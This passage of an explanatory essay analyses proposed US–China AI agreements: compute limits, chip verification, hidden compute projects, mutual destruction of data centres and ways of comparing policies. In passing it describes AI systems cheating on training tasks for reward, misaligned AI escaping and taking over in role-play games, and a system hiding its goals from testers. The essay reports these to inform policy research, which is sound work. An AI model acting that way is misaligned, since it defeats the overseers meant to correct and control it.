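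MIRI's treaty would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supply a full draft, which aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The main rules are:

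- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers may not do work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

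The upper limit is low enough to stop developers from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous AI, and governments could change the limit later.

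The treaty's limit on chips makes its limit on training harder to evade. If each of 16 chips performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but about four years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore hide a modest training run but would find it hard to hide a forbidden one. Better algorithms would weaken this protection by getting more capability out of the same number of operations, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

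Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Members would pressure countries outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt superintelligence projects if necessary. The draft also includes a staged version, in which governments start from present conditions and build up to the full agreement.

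Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They thought it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but saw no political will for it. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

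### Slowing or stopping

Supporters of the two approaches disagree about whether researchers need more capable AI to make AI safe. Kokotajlo thinks that people working without AI help would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion expert-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, plausibly could in a few years. Researchers would first train AIs that are honest in ordinary circumstances. Those AIs would then help find methods that guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances.

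In Kokotajlo's account, people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail before it gets that far, because officials would approve an AI that only seemed honest. The AI Futures Project also considers a mistaken approval the most likely way for the plan to fail. Every increase in the capability limit is another chance to make that mistake. If ten increases each carry a 2% risk, the total risk is about 18%. A halt avoids this danger only until training resumes.

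They also disagree about how long an agreement can last. Governments may abandon it, and a longer agreement gives covert projects more time to succeed. Alexander adds that better chips and algorithms may eventually let a university train a dangerous AI. He also notes that a long delay leaves people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

An example with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine. Suppose Plan A takes ten years and carries a 20% risk of a fatal misjudgement, while a halt carries a 5% risk but takes thirty years because people do the safety research without better AI. Suppose also that any collapse of the deal counts as failure.

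| Chance each year that the deal collapses | Plan A succeeds | The halt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 20% |
| 1% | 72% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 76% | 82% |

Plan A does much better if agreements are fragile, and the halt does better if they are very stable. If more capable AI did not speed up safety research, Plan A would need thirty years too, and the halt would do better in every row. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes similar advice from the AI Futures Project, which says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety early on. Kokotajlo would consider switching to Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable.

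### What separates these futures from a race

Despite their differences, Plan A and the two halts have much in common when compared with the futures in which countries or companies race.

| | Race or slowdown by one country | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make AI safe | Months, or a few years if sabotage works | About ten years in Plan A, and possibly decades under a halt |
| Visibility | Developers and governments hide their most advanced work | Each side can check what the others are doing |
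| Incentive to race | Whoever slows down may lose | Rivals slow down too, and everyone can see it |
| Power | A few companies or one government may control the strongest AI | Many companies share the frontier in Plan A, and nobody builds superintelligence during a halt |
| Use of the time | Safety research competes with the need to stay ahead | Researchers can test, retrain and start again |

How much time a pause adds depends on visibility and on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

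An agreement may leave power unevenly spread. MIRI's treaty would give the United States and China most of the authority over its rules, and Plan A would let them decide how capable AI may become. Kokotajlo claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than in a race, but he doesn't claim it would be less concentrated than it is today. A president who wanted to abuse the system would find it harder, however, if the public could read how companies trained their AI and other countries had equally capable AI.

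### Why delay is not enough

Extra time helps only if people use it well. Kokotajlo gives the example of the programming exercises that companies use to train AI. Some probably cannot be solved honestly, so an AI can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies try to remove these exercises but have more urgent priorities during a race. With more time, they could clean up the training data and retrain the AI.

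They could also keep using AI whose reasoning people can read, instead of switching to more efficient designs. A company in a race would find it very hard to justify using a readable design that was five times less efficient.

The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises illustrate what can happen when people waste the delay. In about ten of the roughly 100 exercises run so far, the players began with the United States and China informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others, but a few still ended badly. In one, the governments sharply limited compute without finding out what developers used it for. Alignment research made little progress in several years because few people could work with advanced AI and AI could not help with the research. A new American administration then lifted the limits, developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned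 AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls similar outcomes happening about twice.

In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. A slowdown can therefore give researchers enough time to solve alignment and still fail to protect people from those who control the AI.

In the more common exercises, which begin with a race, governments sometimes agreed to shut AI down only after a dangerous system had escaped. Three or four of these exercises ended with an international group controlling most of the world's compute, a covert project still running, and a rogue AI hiding on scattered computers. The players ran out of time before finding out which of the three would win.

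These games offer suggestive evidence about the plan but don't test it, because the sample is small and a player decides whether the AI is misaligned. Still, the failures have plausible causes, and poor access to new models also holds back safety research in CFG's "Unstable pause" scenario.

Plan A could also waste time by failing to encourage safety research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* criticizes the plan for saying too little about how to do this, even though the plan's success depends on solving alignment. Companies that must publish everything gain less from each discovery, which slows the race but could also discourage useful work. Governments might have to pay for much of the safety research.

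### Is the realism uneven?

The AI Futures Project paid the researcher Richard Ngo to criticise its drafts, and Ngo published his remaining objections as "Selective optimism". He argues that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, so its writers have to choose how optimistic to be. He objects that they assume the US government will be remarkably wise but hardly consider that the United States and China might trust each other to act sensibly. He also worries that describing a race as the natural course of events makes a race more likely.

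Ngo expects domestic politics to matter more than the writers assume. Republicans and Democrats each fear that the other side will use AI against them, and China's leaders care a great deal about stability. Each government may therefore become cautious before superintelligence arrives, whatever the other does. Even at the height of the Cold War, civil rights and other domestic conflicts took up much of America's attention.

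Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that much of this was right. The story too readily accepted that America cannot regulate AI until China does. It should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. Regulating first would bring benefits sooner, make the American offer more convincing, and protect against the possibility that AI research speeds up while diplomats are still talking.

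It still makes sense to assume distrust when designing a deal, because an agreement that works between suspicious governments should also work between friendly ones, while the reverse is not true. Assuming wise leadership has no such advantage, because a plan that works under an excellent president may fail under an ordinary one. Ngo's charge of unevenness is therefore strongest where it concerns the US government.

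Ngo also objects to the speed of the ending. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people hand over important powers to AI in 2040, which leaves ordinary citizens little time to understand the change or consent to it. Ngo advised the group to remove all dates after the deal, since nobody can predict how fast safety research will go. Having 2040 in the title could suggest that the group recommends a handover by that year. The group can reply that the pause can be extended, but someone who reads only the title will not know that.

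Kokotajlo accepts that the story could have separated its recommendations from its predictions more clearly. For example, the group recommends a citizens' dividend with some foreign aid. It would prefer equal payments in the long run, but predicts that foreigners would get less than Americans.

Other readers doubt the story for more general reasons. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, describes it as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand. In a survey of reactions on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz tells those who think the plan will never happen to find an alternative. That is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts that a race would be disastrous, but it does not make Plan A more likely.

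### Growth of 50% a year

In Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis and others doubt that an economy could grow by even 50% a year. Plan A's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, although Alexander adjusts these figures for extreme falls in prices, which makes them hard to compare with today's incomes.

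Kokotajlo replies that sceptics tend to imagine wider use of today's AI, whereas the story describes AI that can do any expert's job. Such AI would be a new population of workers, first at desks and then, with robots, in factories and on building sites. This population would grow as fast as factories could produce chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. If people and AIs were interchangeable and AIs made up half the workforce, doubling the number of AIs in a year would enlarge the workforce by 50%. If AIs made up 90% of the workforce, it would grow by 90%.

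However, output may not rise in proportion to the number of workers. Land, energy, raw materials and permits could run short, and some tasks might still need people. If every product required a fixed amount of human work, and that work was a tenth of the total, automating everything else could raise output at most tenfold. An economy growing by 85% a year would reach that limit in less than four years. These constraints therefore seem to be a stronger objection to a long period of such growth than to a short one.

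Growth this fast would be dangerous in itself. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold within ten years, and America could easily crush its rival. This is one reason the Consortium limits growth and confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

The growth forecast is also politically useful because it lets the group offer people who want rapid progress most of what they hope for. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If growth turned out much lower, the dividend would be smaller and governments would have less to lose by leaving the deal. The case for avoiding a race would still hold, since an AI could escape human control without first producing much economic growth. That case would weaken only if growth was low because AI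 had stayed far less capable than the group expects. Alexander accepts this, and says that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, none of the plan will matter much.

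## Whether an agreement could be reached, verified and kept

Plan A and a halt both require the United States and China to accept limits on a technology in which each would like to lead, and to keep to those limits and check each other's compliance for a decade or more.

### Why each side might accept a tie

China has the clearer motive for a deal because it is behind. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's prediction that America's compute advantage will widen its lead, and its argument that falling behind becomes more frightening as AI grows more powerful.

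An American president who agreed to restraint would be giving up a likely win. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that leading powers have restrained themselves before, in nuclear arms control, and that the leader has more to gain from restraint in this case. Superintelligence could turn on the country that built it or help one person seize power there, whereas a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, and a president could hardly use them to become a dictator at home.

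An example with invented numbers shows when both countries would sign. Suppose winning the race and keeping control of the AI is worth 1 to the winner, a tie that ends safely is worth 0.5 to each country, and every other result is worth nothing. If an agreement has an 85% chance of leading to a safe tie, it is worth 0.425 to each country.

| US chance of finishing first | Chance that the winner keeps control | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers the agreement |
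|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | Both |
| 80% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.14 | Only China |
| 60% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.28 | Both, the US narrowly |

Whether the United States would sign a deal depends on how dangerous the race looks and how secure the American lead is. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that the United States can protect its lead. According to the paper, a shortage of compute holds China's laboratories back, and they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying the abilities of American models. Someone who accepts this might prefer closing the loopholes to signing a deal. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it also has a commercial interest in the argument.

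China's leaders may not think they are losing. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) puts America's lead in AI at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power might see no need for one of the most invasive deals in history, even if it did need one. One of *AI 2040*'s writers replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more, because the country that is behind has more to gain from one. The same writer conceded that this argument is weaker if China's leaders don't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

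Nuclear history is only partly encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks the plan was not hopelessly far from working and that the world is further from a cold war now than it was then, but worries about how long a real nuclear deal took. The two countries did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and governments may not have that long to reach an agreement on AI.

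### Terms that nobody has settled

Plan A has detailed rules for inspecting data centres but almost none for settling disputes between governments. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

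The critic objects that governments usually sign agreements so that raw power does not decide every dispute. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, accept a procedure for settling disputes. Under Plan A, each government would give its main rival the power to cripple its economy, and it would want to know how a dispute would be handled before it reached that point. Such a procedure is hard to design with only two main parties, since neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

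In reply, the AI Futures Project writer said the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that even the loose version would be better than the current situation. That is a fair answer to someone choosing between Plan A and a race, but it does less to address the critic's main worry that governments would refuse to sign something so vague.

Plan A eventually limits how many robots each country may make. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* sees no natural way to divide the quota, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement and adding them a year or two later.

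### Diplomacy in December 2026

The most concrete recent commitments come from American companies. President Trump and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

- technical controls, including monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
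- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire the auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. But the accord does not limit compute or capability, and the companies have no common auditor or testing method. No Chinese company signed it, and it gives China no way to check what American companies are doing. It may help a later treaty mainly by training auditors and getting companies used to being audited. That would fit Kokotajlo's revised view that the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same.

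On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek an agreement among governments called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has described a set of principles, without a limit on training or inspectors to enforce one.

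In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology. It could give governments a place to negotiate, but as proposed it would promote AI development and would not require China or anyone else to slow down.

### Why governments would count chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. It might cover the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, or the ways people use a finished model.

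Chips are the easiest place to start verifying an agreement. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few manufacturers make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Most of the chips are in data centres, which can be as large as a small city and use as much electricity as a power station produces. Algorithms are harder to track because they leave no such physical evidence and can be emailed across borders.

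*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to find, and many sites can increasingly work together as one, but the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Once each government had declared its chips, inspectors would count them on site and install cameras to make sure none left. Other inspectors would watch the factories, so every new chip also went to a monitored site. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, partly by using manufacturers' customer records.

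A chip's location does not show what it is being used for, because the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for the hours that chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 71 million went to permitted work, at most 1 million remain, so a banned training run that needs 5 million cannot have taken place there that month.

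Inspectors could check a random sample of tasks rather than all of them. If they re-ran a random 1% of a data centre's declared work, they would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of catching at least one of 100 false records. With 1,000 false records, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart assessed the main methods on the assumption that well-funded governments would try to defeat them.

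| Method | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Confirm that declared chips stay in place | Possible immediately, if governments grant access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Check many kinds of claim, including claims about research | Well established in other fields |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Let chips serve customers but make joint training inefficient | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
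| A secure processor attached to each chip | Compare the chip's activity with what its owner declared | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Check a data centre's records | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own location | Reduce the need for visits | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure tests of another country's model | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions are close, but may not withstand a determined government |

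Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart examined need years of research and development. But on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology, because they can check things that no remote device can yet check reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider many agreements feasible even at short notice if political leaders are strongly committed. Their study assumes this commitment and is not evidence that leaders will have it.

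Researchers at Oxford similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would combine simple monitoring hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified site that could check the results without exposing private information.

Engineers have begun building prototype verification devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system, which uses one rack of Nvidia H200 chips to re-run declared work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo would profit from demand for such equipment, so the results from Lucid's site should be more informative than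 either company's own forecasts. Amodo's pilot is also far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

*Introducing Plan A* allows one to two years to get the monitoring technology ready, so for a deal in 2029, engineers would need to start well before the politicians agree. Kokotajlo estimates that the first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Money is therefore a minor obstacle compared with time and access. If the technology came late, *AI 2040* would still favour the plan, but expects it to be slower, riskier and more expensive.

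Some important facts would remain hard to verify even with perfect equipment. Inspectors could prove they had tested the right model and still not know whether the tests were any good, because the science of evaluating AI is young. Verifying the draft treaty's ban on certain research would also depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, because a researcher can develop an idea with very little compute.

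### How much compute could stay hidden

*AI 2040* estimates that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal (an 80% range) if it had begun preparing a year earlier. The estimate assumes that both the Chinese project and the American inspectors are competent. In the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, or 0.25%. Scott Alexander's figure of 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* is close to the pessimistic end of the range. Kokotajlo's statement that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres is not an estimate of hidden compute, because the remaining 1% includes ordinary small sites that nobody is trying to hide.

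Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its country a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that compute drives much of AI progress, so a project with little of it moves slowly. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the group's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule holds for smaller amounts, a project with a share s of the compute is slower by a factor of

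5^(log₁₀(1/s))

A hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would take about 19 years to do work that would take all of the world's compute one year. With 0.25%, it would take about 66 years.

This rough calculation assumes that the hidden project gets no help from better algorithms. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after about six years 1.5% of today's compute could do what all of it can do now. Plan A makes the problem worse in one respect, because it requires companies to publish research that a hidden project could read. Plan A accepts this in return for openness, and tries to limit the damage by getting most of the progress from more compute, which a hidden project cannot get from published research.

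The open projects would also keep growing. In the story, the world's compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033, so the share held by a hidden project that could not add chips would fall from 1.5% to 0.015%. The hidden project would be far behind the open ones by the time it achieved anything. Under a halt, the open projects would stop advancing, and the same hidden project could eventually overtake them.

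The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* finished the review more nervous about covert projects, because the estimates depend on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute a dangerous AI needs. In the discussion under thezvi's introduction to the plan, a reader asked what would happen if a hidden project found a more brain-like design. By common estimates, the human brain performs roughly as many operations a second as one H100 chip, so hundreds of thousands of chips might be more than enough for someone who knew how to use them. The reply was that such leaps have rarely come from projects with far less compute than the leaders, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That supports a low probability of such a leap in any one year, but the risk builds up over a long agreement.

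The writers expect checking compliance to become easier with time. In the story, reliable lie detection for people makes it hard for officials to conceal a project, because anyone who refuses a test needs an excuse. The reviewer gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be good enough in time. Even then, it would arrive years after the deal begins, and governments would need it most at the start.

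### How long agreements last

The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted about three decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Alexander concludes that governments should plan to get what they need from an AI deal within a decade or two.

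Falling training costs also limit how long an agreement could be verified, because inspectors could not watch every university department that might be able to train a dangerous AI. Alexander thinks that governments could slow this trend without much sacrifice, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic growth.

An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose, but governments have little experience of planning for that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly explain how one country can leave.

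Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, leave countries enough sovereignty, are easy to verify, and have worked before. These criteria often conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed ten-year period ends, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might disagree with its conclusions and resent its power.

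Finke recommends keeping the limits in place for a fixed period while a new organisation works out what must be true before development can safely continue. Governments would then raise the limits in steps as developers met those conditions. A country could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a rapid build-up by a country outside the agreement.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so that if an outsider suddenly began building one, members would have time to respond before it was ready. The period is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements that Finke uses for comparison, but it could still be too long for Plan A if, as Kokotajlo thinks, a collapse in 2033 might lead to superintelligence within a month. A country that stopped complying on the day it gave notice could then build superintelligence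 before the notice expired, so inspections would have to continue throughout.

### Destroying each other's data centres

Finke assumes that a country that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation. *AI 2040* proposes a stronger deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction, which relies on the data centres in Mongolia and Canada and on the chip codes. A government that cheated would lose the compute it needed to profit from cheating.

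This deterrent has to hold because Plan A lets compute grow so much. Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city by people trying to control a fire. Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as at the start of the deal, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year at the start would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

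According to Forethought's analysis, if one country violates the agreement, the other has to detect the violation quickly and reliably, be willing to destroy the compute, and do so before the AI has done its work. A delay of a few days at any of these points could be fatal. More participants would make this harder. If Europe also had leading data centres, for example, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

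Davidson worries most that a country would be unwilling to punish another for cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because each country holds back for fear of retaliation. Under compute destruction, the same fear would discourage the injured country from punishing the cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. Preventing quick rebuilding might also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

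Growth could weaken the threat to destroy data centres. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the destruction of both countries' data centres as a loss of 10. If destroying them would remove the danger, the government should do so whenever it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If the economy comes to depend on AI and the loss from destroying the data centres rises to 50, the chance has to be above 50%. A new president who was less worried about AI might never act.

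China would have an additional reason to hesitate before destroying both sides' compute. Davidson notes that in 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only about a tenth as much if both sides had only the older chips they keep in storage. The critic of the deal fears instead that a country that depends less on AI would be tempted to destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage.

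Several replies partly answer these objections. If an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster one adds little risk. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the danger depends on how well people understand alignment when an explosion begins, and that they should understand it better after years of research. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

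Thomas Larsen, one of *AI 2040*'s writers, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Nobody knows yet whether verification and destruction will be reliable, so Davidson would start by limiting chips. Governments could permit more data centres later if both methods proved reliable, but would find it very hard to tear down existing ones.

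The arrangement also needs willing host countries. A commentator quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack them there. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the money was good.

### Surveillance and state power

Many readers objected that a system able to track nearly every AI chip would amount to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections. These controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not turned the United States into a dictatorship,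 and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14.

Chips should be easier to regulate than pills because there are fewer factories and the companies are larger. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. Phones and laptops would not need a licence. Training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world, and nobody could organise that in secret. If people came to own about twice as many of these devices, governments might have to tax the devices or require designs that cannot train AI.

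Alexander admits that the ban on new open-weight models after 2030 involves a real loss of freedom, but adds that there might be few to ban, since companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

The comparison with medicines works well for the ownership of chips but less well for what people do with them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that inspectors' equipment could give governments access to people's exchanges with AI, at a time when businesses, engineers and political campaigns all rely on it. Plan A promises customers privacy, but according to the critique, it would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run with a full guarantee that nobody keeps the data, compared with up to 100 billion without one. Medicine sales are not fully private either, because pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors across the state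 can search.

The AI Futures Project writer answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the plans without a deal, in which fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. The writer also said Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, governments could remove two of the most disputed rules without weakening the plan much. Another commenter doubted that governments would want to remove them, since the officials who carry out a plan can always agree among themselves on a version that gives them more power. Plan A includes an elaborate deterrent to stop governments from building forbidden AI, but nothing comparable to stop them from reading their citizens' conversations.

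### Evidence that leaders explain away

Somebody has to decide what inspectors' findings mean. In several of the failure scenarios in *AI 2040*, the monitoring works but people ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate a risk because they want their project to succeed, or a leader decides it is time to push ahead and dares the rest of the world to respond.

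Nuclear deterrence has an advantage here because radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. The sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed test result or an unexplained gap in a data centre's records. The critic compares this to learning about a nuclear launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could always find an expert who thought the evidence was harmless.

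Openness gives some protection, because foreign governments and independent researchers would see much of the same evidence without the same motive to dismiss it. Governments could also decide, before anyone had a particular project to defend, which findings would stop a training run. A precise rule leaves less room for excuses, but Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy its wording whether or not their AI had become any safer.

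## Comparing policy options across scenarios

An agreement that might collapse can still be better than every alternative. Analysts can compare policies by imagining one policy in several scenarios to see where it fails, scoring several policies in each scenario and applying a decision rule, or estimating each policy's chance of success.

### Stress-testing one policy

The Government Office for Science designed its five scenarios for 2030 partly to stress-test policies. Officials imagine a policy operating in each scenario, then ask how well it would work and how they would have to adapt it. They can also use the scenarios to look for early warnings and to check whether a plan would survive an unexpected shock.

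As an invented example, suppose Britain required developers to let government testers examine their most capable models before releasing them there.

| Scenario | How the rule might fare | What might have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Tests are cheap and find few serious problems | Ministers may want to cut the testers' budget, so it needs protection |
| Open Frontier | People download foreign models nearly as good as the best, whatever the rule | More spending on defences against misuse |
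| Augmented Growth | Allies accept one another's test results | Very little |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies could withhold their models instead of complying | Britain bargains jointly with other countries |
| Take-Off | The leading system hides its goals from testers and is dangerous before its release | Testing before developers use a model internally, and an emergency plan |

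The exercise shows that the rule depends on two things its supporters might take for granted: that Britain can influence the developers, and that the danger begins when a model is released. Officials could then look for a version that relies on neither.

The rule does well in two of the five scenarios, but that doesn't mean it would work 40% of the time, because the scenarios have no probabilities. The table also doesn't show whether another policy would do better. Officials who like a policy may find it easy to imagine it succeeding, so a sceptical colleague should probably fill in the table.

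### Average, worst case and regret

Analysts can choose between policies by scoring each one in each scenario. The scenarios below differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, and the invented scores run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for an excellent outcome.

| Policy | Safety is easy | Safety is fairly hard | Safety is very hard | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
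| Light rules | 100 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Domestic slowdown | 70 | 65 | 35 | 57 | 35 | 30 |
| International halt | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If safety is very hard, the halt scores 50 and light rules score 10, so a government that chose light rules has a regret of 40. If safety is easy, a government that chose the halt has a regret of 60.

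Light rules have the highest average score, the halt has the best worst-case score, and the domestic slowdown has the smallest maximum regret. Officials who agree on every number in the table could therefore recommend different policies if they use different criteria.

The average gives equal weight to all three scenarios. If "very hard" is more likely than the other two, and those two are equally likely, the domestic slowdown has the highest average when the chance of "very hard" is between about 41% and 62.5%. Above 62.5%, the halt does. Supporters of these policies may therefore owe much of their disagreement to different views of how hard safety is.

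The other two rules do not require probabilities, but each has a drawback. Comparing policies only by their worst scores gives full weight to a scenario even if it is extremely unlikely. Regret depends on which options are on the list. If the halt is removed, the largest regret is 25 for light rules and 30 for the domestic slowdown, so light rules become the better choice even though neither policy's scores have changed.

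A robust policy does acceptably well in many scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The domestic slowdown is robust if a score of 35 is acceptable. If a score of 35 means that humans would probably lose control, none of these policies is robust, and finding a better policy is more important for the government than improving the rule it uses to choose among them.

A plan can also be fragile because it needs too many things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for this, listing eight conditions that must all hold, and prefers plans that would still work if some of their conditions failed.

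### Odds for the five plans

In a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland estimated how well the plans in *AI 2040* would turn out. The figures Hamamoto reports are Lifland's medians over the different ways a government might carry out each plan, assuming it starts in early 2029.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Five writers' odds of adoption |
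|---|---|---|---|---|
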